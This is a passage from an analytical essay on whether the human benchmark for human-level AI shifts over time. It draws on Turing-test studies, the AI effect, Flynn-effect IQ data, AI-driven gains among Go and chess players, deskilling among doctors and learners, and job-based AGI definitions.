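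Machines do less well in other formats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people correctly distinguished a real group discussion from an AI-generated one 61% of the time.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked whether a machine passes because its text is just like a person's or because judges miss the differences. They showed 3,824 people, and the GPT models themselves, pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. They measured how well judges could tell the answers apart on a scale where 0 means guessing. Against GPT-5's answers, people scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the person's. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks. A simple statistical model using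 features such as length, punctuation and typing errors identified the source 92.5% of the time. GPT-5's answers were therefore recognizably different from people's, but human judges made poor use of the clues. This suggests that a pass depends partly on who is judging, though it doesn't overturn Jones and Bergen's result, because the study didn't use live conversations.

Opinion of the Turing test fell after machines passed it. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that language models routinely pass in casual settings, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense, because fluent text is no longer a rare sign of thought. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Gonçalves is more critical of this change and asks who, before these models existed, would have claimed that learning and using language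 took no intelligence.

### "Whatever machines haven't done yet"

People in the field noticed this pattern long ago. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck recalled that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that each time researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, people decide that it is just computation.

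The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Hofstadter quoted him as saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler later said that his remark had been about *intelligence*, which he defined as whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's wording is close to Rich's definition of AI as a research field, and a field can reasonably drop problems once it has solved them. Under Tesler's wording, no machine could ever be intelligent. He was describing how people behave, and his description is fairly accurate.

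Dropping a task that a machine has mastered can change the verdict on the machine only if the comparison lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If the machine has to match people at every task, dropping a mastered one makes no difference, because that task was not holding it back. The hypothetical machine in the first section passed against the typical adults of year 10 because its leads of 25 points at translation and 10 at summarizing contracts outweighed a deficit of 3 at planning journeys, so it fails if translation and contracts stop counting.

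### Are people defending what makes them different?

One explanation for the AI effect is that people want to feel special, so they move the definition of intelligence away from whatever machines can do. In 2023, Santoro and Monin published five studies with 5,111 participants that tested a version of this idea. Simmons describes the main studies.

The researchers listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including logic, language, memory and recognizing faces, and ten as distinctively human, including humor, morality, love and having a personality. To check, they asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

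About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. Further experiments tested whether this was because participants were treating a nonhuman thing as human or telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. In another experiment, just mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce the effect.

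Santoro and Monin had also expected the AI group to give *lower* ratings to the shared attributes, but they write in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people did not view these attributes as any less essential. They call their finding "the AI effect", but it is only half of what McCorduck and Tesler described, because people came to value the attributes machines lacked without devaluing the shared ones.

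Even so, that half alone could change a verdict. In the example above, suppose translation and contracts each keep a weight of 1 while the weight of journey planning rises to 12. The machine's total is then 25 + 10 − 36 = −1, and it fails, although nobody has argued that translation matters less.

The experiments are also limited here because they measured what people consider essential to being *human*, not what they count as intelligent. A person might consider logic central to human nature and still deny that a logical machine is intelligent, or might value love more highly after reading about AI without thinking of love as a kind of intelligence. The participants also read about AI in the months before ChatGPT appeared. Since then, GPT-4.5 has beaten real people at seeming human by imitating a personality. If people are defending their distinctiveness, they should now put less emphasis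 on humor and personality, which machines can at least appear to have, and more on inner states such as love. Repeating the study would test this prediction.

Research on art gives more direct evidence of this devaluing. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people like the same artwork less, consider it less creative and feel less awe when it is labeled as AI-made. The effect is stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative, as one would expect if they were protecting that belief. The artwork's quality can't explain the difference, since only the label changes. But some people may rate the artwork lower because they assume that AI-made art takes less effort.

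This explanation also fits the history poorly. People stopped regarding Prony's workers as thinkers when no machine was competing with them, and Jefferson and Polanyi dismissed chess before a machine could play it. Jefferson and Polanyi may have been worried about future machines, but Prony is unlikely to have been.

### Does an explanation make a process seem less intelligent?

Turing suggested a different reason in a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes. He wrote that how intelligent something looks depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If people can explain and predict its behavior, they have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". So two people might disagree about the same machine because one has worked out its rules. Gonçalves thinks Turing wanted ordinary people as judges because he expected experts to explain the intelligence away.

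This fits the early cases well. Prony's team showed how to break a hard calculation into additions that anyone could do, and calculation began to look unintelligent, whether or not a machine did it. Jefferson and Polanyi's complaint about chess was that it followed rules.

Turing's account fits recent cases less well. AlphaGo's designers could explain how they had trained it, but not why it preferred a particular move, and some of its moves surprised the best players in the world. Language models are even harder to explain or predict. On Turing's account, people should be strongly tempted to see intelligence in them, and many users are. But skeptics dismiss them as pattern matchers as confidently as earlier skeptics dismissed Deep Blue. Perhaps people stop seeing intelligence once they have a rough idea of the kind of process involved, even when nobody can follow the details.

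Knowing how something works is a poor reason to deny that it is intelligent, unless the explanation reveals a limit on what it can do. If Hawkins and Blakeslee's *On Intelligence* had been completely right about the cortex, people would not have become any less intelligent. ELIZA's rules, however, do reveal a limit. Anyone who reads them can see that the program turns the user's statements into questions and can't handle a conversation that requires anything more, which is a good reason to think less of it.

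### Was the test a poor proxy?

Researchers chose chess as a test of machine intelligence because people who play it well seem to be good at thinking in general, and they assumed that the same would hold for machines. If that assumption turns out to be false, it makes sense to stop using the test.

Suppose an observer gives an unfamiliar machine a 10% chance of having broad ability, and believes that broad ability makes a machine ten times as likely to beat the world chess champion. A win should then raise the estimate to about 53%, because the odds go from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9. Deep Blue's win showed that a specialized search program could also beat the champion. If the observer now thinks that a win is equally likely with or without broad ability, a win by another unfamiliar machine should leave the estimate at 10%. The observer has learned that winning at chess doesn't require broad ability,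 and is right to change the test. Chess may still be a useful test for people, since no person plays by checking 200 million positions a second.

A Go program's skill can fail to extend even to unusual positions in Go. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a program that normally plays far above the human level. He slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups of stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board, a trick that another computer program had discovered. A good human player would have seen the danger. The method behind such programs is more general, though. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, used one learning procedure for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, although it had to learn each game separately.

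The chess argument does not work for conversation, because a language model that can hold a conversation can also translate, write programs and answer questions in mathematics. Jones and Bergen found a different fault in the Turing test. A measure of intelligence should reflect ability, but the test's scores did not do so reliably. With the short prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable at nearly everything else. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona raised its score from 36% to 73% without making it any better at reasoning.

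The interrogators' behavior helps explain it. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing had imagined questions about arithmetic and chess. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged a witness human for not knowing something. Turing noted in 1950 that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic, and he suggested that the machine make deliberate mistakes. A language model has to hide much more, since it can answer questions on topics that most people know little about. Jones and Bergen suggest that because computers already excel at logic and numbers, people have come to see social intelligence as the hardest part of being human to imitate. If so, the AI effect has changed how people conduct the Turing test as well as what they think of the result.

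There is therefore a good case for no longer treating chess or the Turing test as a measure of general intelligence, because of what they fail to measure. Most people may instead change their minds because they wish to remain special or are disappointed to see how a trick works. Those causes don't justify revising the standard, but they don't show that the revision is wrong either, since people with a motive are sometimes right.

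### Telling a fair revision from a retreat

The most useful way to check if critics are moving the standard is to see whether they stated their criterion before a machine met it. Hawkins and Blakeslee rejected the Turing test in 2004, when no machine was close to passing, so they would not be moving the standard if they ignored the recent results. Someone who used to cite chatbots' failures as proof that machines couldn't think has less justification for ignoring those results, because if failing the test was evidence against intelligence, passing it must be at least some evidence for it.

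Setting a criterion early doesn't help much if nobody can check whether a machine meets it. In 1949, Jefferson demanded more than the use of language. He wanted a machine to write a sonnet or compose a concerto *because of* thoughts and emotions that it felt. Machines now write sonnets, but no reader can tell from the poem whether the machine felt anything, so Jefferson could have kept his position forever. His demand may be reasonable as a position about consciousness, but it can't be used to test ability.

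Revising a criterion late is also fair if the reason is a discovery about the test. Hofstadter predicted that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess, and he admitted he was wrong after Deep Blue. But someone who was wrong about chess and then about Go has reason to be less confident about the next ability that supposedly requires real intelligence, and to say in advance what result would change their mind.

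Finally, a reason for revising the standard has to apply to people as well. Monin points out that humans also learn by imitation and rely on shortcuts and faulty rules of thumb. If "it's only pattern matching" disqualifies a machine, it may also disqualify much of what people do when they recognize a face or choose a move in Go. The complaint about KataGo meets this condition, because a person who could not see that a large group of stones was about to be captured would not count as a master either.

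## Do human abilities change enough to move the standard?

Even if everyone agreed on which abilities count as intelligence, the human standard would move whenever people got better or worse at using them. Intelligence tests provide the longest record of such changes.

### The Flynn effect

An IQ is a comparison with other people. The test's publisher gives the questions to a large sample and converts the number of correct answers, the raw score, to a scale on which the sample averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15:

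*IQ* = 100 + 15 × (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *r* is a person's raw score, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the sample's raw scores. Every decade or two, the publisher repeats the process with a new sample. Psychologists call this re-norming.

In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn noticed that each new sample used to set the norms for IQ tests did better than the one before. People who took both an old test and a new one usually got a higher IQ on the old one, because its norms came from a weaker sample. Flynn calculated that Americans had gained 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points a decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect. He later found gains in 14 countries, including about 20 points in 30 years among Dutch conscripts on a test of visual patterns. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost 4 million people in 31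 countries and found an average gain of 2.8 points a decade.

Suppose a machine in 1950 answers as many IQ test questions correctly as the average person, so its IQ is 100, and it never changes. If people gain 3 points a decade, the average person in 2000 scores 115 on the 1950 norms. Re-norming resets that performance to 100, so the machine's score falls to 85. It has dropped from the 50th percentile to the 16th while giving the same answers. It would still score 100 on the 1950 norms, and both scores are correct because they compare the machine with people from different years.

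The example assumes that the questions and the spread of scores stay the same. It also assumes that a test designed for people measures something meaningful in a machine, which is doubtful. But any standard that uses percentiles of living people depends on how well those people perform. DeepMind's 2026 framework uses such percentiles, so a new sample of adults in ten years could change the rating of an unchanged system. The score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed would not move, because full marks represent mastery of the material.

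Scores have also fallen in some countries. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 that scores on the tests Norway gives its conscripts rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. They found the same pattern among brothers, so immigration and differences in family size cannot be the main explanation. Researchers in Denmark and Finland have reported falls since the late 1990s. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues examined scores from about 394,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores for verbal reasoning and visual patterns fell, while scores for mentally rotating shapes rose. Participants chose to take the test, so part of the change may reflect who took it.

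If the trend reversed and average human scores fell, the machine's IQ would rise without any improvement in the machine. A fall of 2 points a decade from 2000 would raise its IQ from 85 to 89 by 2020.

### Did people become more intelligent or better at tests?

Flynn doubted that people had become so much more intelligent. Taken literally, his figures give the average person of 1900 an IQ of about 70 by modern norms, which is roughly the threshold for intellectual disability. The gains were also uneven. Between the late 1940s and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on questions that asked what two things have in common, but only about 2 on arithmetic and general knowledge.

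Flynn's favorite example was a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common, to which the expected answer is that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, which is sensible but earns no credit. He thought that schools and modern jobs had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to reason about hypothetical cases. That is an improvement, but a narrower one than a rise in general intelligence.

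Others suspect that people have become used to tests and are more willing to guess when they don't know an answer. In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues examined five sets of data to check whether people of equal underlying ability but different generations would get the same scores on each part of a test. They mostly would not, so the rise in scores can't be due to underlying ability alone. But underlying ability probably explains some of the rise. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob concluded in 2018 that each additional year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, and average schooling grew by several years over the century.

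This dispute matters little for comparing people and machines on a particular task, because the comparison uses the scores people actually get. It does matter for claims about intelligence in general. If half of the 15-point gain came from familiarity with tests, people's real ability rose by only 7.5 points, and the unchanged machine would rank at about the 31st percentile instead of the 16th.

### What Go and chess players learned from machines

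The Flynn effect began long before AI, but machines can also improve human abilities. The clearest evidence comes from Go, because professionals have recorded their games for decades and superhuman programs arrived within about a year.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used the program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo would have chosen. They included only the first 60 moves of each game and allowed for lasting differences in skill between players.

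The quality of play in Go hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and similar programs became available. Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before 2016, the first move to depart from them was typically 0.61 points worse than other moves on the study's index of quality. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse, so players had become much better at finding good new moves.

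Go players may have improved partly by memorizing the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as AI, which suggests copying. But Shin and colleagues found gains where copying is unlikely. About 60% of the moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by move 21 about 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Players also replied better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. A player could still imitate a program's general style without memorizing its moves, but that would be a form of learning.

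A comparison of this kind can't rule out other causes, such as better coaching, but a natural experiment among Go players in the Korean army helps. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarizes the research on Go, reports that players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while army players without access did not. It also cites Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then leveled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

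Chess players have studied with superhuman programs for much longer, but mostly by asking them about particular positions. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas in a program that people did not already have, and then to teach them. Their method had four steps:

1. They took a position and compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation with a worse one, recording the activity inside its neural network at each step as a list of numbers, *z*.
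2. They searched for a list of weights, *v*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, for which the weighted sum *v* · *z* was at least as high at every step of the better line as in the worse one. Each such list was a candidate for a concept.
3. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another program to learn and if it contained something missing from human games.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles.

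In one puzzle, most players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board, which is the only way to preserve its advantage.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and were then better at finding its moves. This suggests that even the best players can learn from a program's internal workings. But the sample was very small, and the study compared the players only with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters won more games afterwards.

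### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

Go and chess players prepare with programs but have to play without them. Doctors often use AI during the task itself, which may give them less practice at doing it alone.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

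The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the system and were less attentive without it.

A change in patients or workload could also explain the drop in the detection rate. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, or the doctors may have been busier. Either change could have lowered the rate on days when the AI was on as well. That rate was 25.3%, compared with the original 28.4%,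 though the difference was not statistically significant.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a prospective trial, meaning they planned the comparison in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The main measure was the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

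| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish and Norwegian rates count different things, so only the changes within each row are comparable. AI helped the less experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it. The apparent lasting gain in their later rate of 36.3% disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. The three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did far fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors showed no significant change.

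The timing may explain why the studies disagree. The doctors in Poland were alternating between days with and without AI, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it is more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. One of the less experienced doctors did only 14 examinations in the last phase, and doctors estimated the size of polyps by eye. Together, the two studies make a large permanent loss look unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

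The Polish study also shows how a falling human score can make a machine look better. Anyone who compared only the days with and without AI after its introduction would conclude that it raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but detection with AI was no higher than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomized trials may have overestimated the benefits of AI in the same way, because doctors in the comparison group were also using it on other patients.

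### Skills that people never acquire

The doctors already knew how to do their job, but a beginner who relies on AI may never acquire the skill.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference (p = 0.010). That group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

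How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had it write all their code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. The study also covered only about an hour's work with one library, and the participants had less reason to learn it than they would in a job.

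*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved a series of problems, some with GPT-5 and some without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers. The table shows the results for these last three problems.

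| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The comparison group therefore lost more of its weakest members. The second experiment instead began with a test taken without AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

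In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the last problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, so this does not prove that hints are harmless.

The experiments measure missed practice and reduced willingness to try, since people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practiced on 11 or 12 problems, while many of those with AI had watched GPT-5 solve them. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

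Missing years of practice could matter much more than missing a quarter of an hour, but existing data can't show whether it does. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes this to gaps in the two main kinds of evidence. Records of how people use AI at work mostly cover those who already have the relevant skills, and don't show who is learning. Controlled experiments measure learning, mostly among students and novices, but are too short to show what happens over a career. It is also getting harder to find people who will work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% still did despite explicit warnings.

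### A model of people and AI changing together

Without long-term data, some researchers use mathematical models. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) track the ability to reason about new problems (*X*), accumulated knowledge and skill (*Y*), and the capability of machines (*Z*).

Without AI, the two human quantities change according to

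*dX/dt* = *μₓ* + *βₓX* + *γₓᵧY*

*dY/dt* = *μᵧ* + *βᵧY* + *γᵧₓX*.

The *μ* terms are constant inputs. The *β* terms describe how each ability's level affects its own growth or decline. The *γ* terms describe how each ability affects the other, because reasoning helps people acquire knowledge and knowledge helps them reason. With the chosen parameter values, *X* settles at about 88 and *Y* at about 105 on an IQ-like scale.

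Machines then alter the *β* and *γ* terms. A tutor that makes people think might strengthen the link from reasoning to knowledge, while a tool that does their thinking might weaken it. The size of the change depends on *R*, the ratio of machine to human capability, through the function

*H* = *R*⁴ / (*R*⁴ + 1).

Jolakoski and colleagues use Hendrycks's scores for GPT-5 to set *R* at 0.54. This makes *H* about 0.08, meaning that AI has about 8% of its maximum effect on people. At *R* = 1, it would have 50%. The effect grows quickly in this model as machines approach human level, but that follows from the formula the researchers chose, not from any observation.

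In the model, the level that machines can reach also depends partly on human abilities. Jolakoski and colleagues call the outcome "augmentation" if *X* and *Y* both settle above their levels without AI, and "decline" if both settle below. Some settings give a mixture of the two. If AI weakens the link from reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable level can disappear. Other settings produce repeated rises and falls.

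This model is a hypothesis about how people and machines might affect each other, and no long-term data support it. Nobody has measured whether AI strengthens or weakens the links between human abilities, so the researchers try both assumptions. The model helps work out what each assumption would imply, but it cannot predict whether people will become more or less capable.

### Ability with and without tools

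People can get better at a task with tools while getting worse at doing it alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people solved more problems while they had AI and fewer once it was gone. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, cite a similar finding that students with unrestricted access to an AI tool did better than their classmates with it and worse without it. They argue that people develop an ability by attempting, failing and revising, so a tool that does these things for a learner removes the chance to learn.

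Here is an example with invented scores. A machine scores 58 on a task in both years.

| | Year 1 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People without tools | 60 | 55 |
| People with tools | 65 | 85 |
| Machine | 58 | 58 |

In year 1 the machine scores below both groups. By year 10 it scores higher than people without tools, because their scores have fallen, but it has gone from 7 points behind people with tools to 27. Observers could report either that machines have reached human level or that they are further from it than before, depending on which group they use as the standard.

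A comparison with people working without tools is better for claims about what people themselves can do, while letting them use tools is usually better for claims about how work gets done, though it partly measures the tools. People's performance without tools can also improve as their tools do. Go professionals studied with AI and then played better without it, probably because they still had to choose every move themselves.

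### How large are these changes?

IQ gains of 3 points a decade equal a fifth of a standard deviation. The short experiments with AI found effects at least as large: 0.20 standard deviations for fractions in the improved design, 0.42 for reading and 0.74 for the new programming library. But these differences appeared within minutes or hours of using AI and may not last, so they are weak evidence of how fast the abilities of a whole population are changing.

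Machines have recently improved much faster than humans. OpenAI's leading model gained 30 points on Hendrycks's scale in two years, and the best forecasting bots nearly closed a large gap with professional forecasters in little more than a year.

Go allows a more direct comparison because players and programs have Elo ratings, which predict how often one will beat another. DeepMind rated the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 at 3,144, and AlphaGo Zero, two years later, at 5,185. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human player has ever exceeded 3,900. A player with that rating would be 1,285 points below AlphaGo Zero and, by the standard formula, would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Human players have improved noticeably since 2016, but not nearly enough to catch up.

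How much the movement of the human standard matters depends on the speed of the machine. If a machine is *g* points behind people and gains *a* points a year while people gain *b*, it catches up after

*g* / (*a* − *b*) years.

Suppose a machine is 30 IQ points behind people, and people gain 0.3 points a year, the rate of the Flynn effect. If the machine gains 15 points a year, it catches up in 2.04 years, only about two weeks later than if people had not improved. If it gains just 1 point a year, it catches up in nearly 43 years instead of 30.

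At the recent pace of AI progress, unaided human ability mostly changes too slowly to make much difference to when machines reach the human standard. These changes matter more when AI progress is slow or when people and machines are nearly tied, as in forecasting, where a small change on either side could reverse the result. They could also matter for particular skills that a whole generation stops learning, but nobody has yet followed people for long enough to find out.

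People's ability with tools can change much faster, because the tools include AI itself. A better AI system can raise its users' scores within days of its release. If the standard allows people to use the latest AI, it can therefore rise almost as quickly as AI improves.

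## What happens to a standard based on jobs when the jobs change?

Many definitions of human-level AI use paid work as the task set *T*. People evidently value the jobs they pay for, and governments already publish long lists of occupations, so researchers don't have to decide for themselves which abilities are signs of intelligence. But the lists change as some jobs disappear, often because machines do them, and people take up others that hardly existed before.

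### Definitions based on paid work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Machines would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure their progress. In lecture slides, he listed sample jobs such as convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. A collection of specialized machines could pass, but Nilsson wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn a job as a new employee does.

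*What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, describes the employment test as more demanding than Ben Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot must enroll at a university and earn a degree. That seems right, since most graduates could do only a few of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

OpenAI chose a similar standard for its 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition once had legal consequences through a contract with Microsoft, but it has since become less prominent. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focus increasingly on the present.

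"Most" could refer to workers, hours or pay. In an economy with 90 cleaners who each earn $30,000 a year and 10 surgeons who each earn $400,000, a machine that did all the cleaning would do the work of 90% of the workers, but that work earns only about 40% of total pay. The machine would meet the standard if "most" refers to workers but not if it refers to pay.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Katja Grace has led four of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their methods. Respondents should ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and consider whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone has adopted them. This standard is much harder to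 meet than Bostrom's HLMI, which requires only that machines can do most professions as well as a typical human.

### How much of today's work is new?

Around 40% of American workers worked in farming in 1900, and only about 2% did by 2000. Machines had taken over most of the plowing, reaping and threshing. As Grace pointed out in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a standard based on replacing workers would therefore count farm machinery as human-level AI. Yet most adults still have jobs, because workers moved into other occupations, many of them new.

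In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimated how much American work is new. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and clerks match each description to an index of about 35,000 job titles. When the clerks keep finding a title that doesn't fit, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. People may do a job for years before its title is added. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910.

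Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded job titles that merely reworded old ones. They estimated that roughly 60% of American work in 2018 was in titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production jobs.

These figures are approximate because the Census Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles. If 30 of an occupation's 50 titles are new and it employs 100,000 people, they count 60,000 as doing new work. This may be too many, since a new title is often a small specialty. When they checked the method against detailed records from 1940, occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than proportional.

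A new job title doesn't always mean a new activity. Autor and colleagues explain that new work often means new expertise within an existing trade, or a niche that has grown, such as nail care. "Solar photovoltaic electrician" entered the index in 2018, but someone with that job still does much of what an electrician did in 1940. The 60% figure is therefore better evidence that job lists go out of date than that most work is new.

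### Where new work comes from

Machines that can do the old jobs may not be able to do the new ones. To find out where new job titles appear, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of jobs. Some patents resembled descriptions of workers' tasks. A 1976 patent for automatic mail processing, for example, matched the work of mail handlers, whom the invention might replace. Other patents resembled job titles, which indicate what an occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the work of nail technicians, who could use the invention to offer a new service.

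New job titles were more common in occupations with many patents like the one for fingernails. Patents like the one for mail did not bring new titles, and they reduced employment. Patents and jobs might both respond to something else, such as a growing market, so Autor and colleagues also traced the effects of breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier and found the same pattern.

In the past, new work has tended to appear where technology made people's services more useful, which is a reason to expect machines to be worse at new work than at old. But a machine that could learn a new job as quickly as a person would not have this weakness, and how often jobs changed would then matter much less.

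### A score that falls while machines improve

Here is an example with invented figures. Machines can do 90% of the work that existed in some earlier year, but only 20% of the work that has appeared since. New work makes up 60% of today's total. On the old list of jobs the machines score 90%. On the current list they score

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48%.

If the standard is doing most work, the same machines easily meet it on the old list but narrowly miss it on the current one. They would meet it on both if they could do 24% of the new work instead of 20%.

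The score on a current list can fall even while machines get better. Suppose they could do 70% of all work in the earlier year. They have since learned to do another 20% of that work and some of the new work, but their score has dropped to 48%.

This happens slowly. If work in the United States changed at a steady rate between 1940 and 2018, about 1.2% of the remaining old work gave way to new work each year. After five years, 6% of all work would be new, and machines that could do 90% of the old work and 20% of the new would score only 4 points lower on an up-to-date list of jobs than on the original. After 40 years, they would score 26 points lower. Forecasters looking a few years ahead can therefore mostly ignore new jobs, unless AI itself makes jobs change much faster than they did in the twentieth century.

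### A fixed list or a current one?

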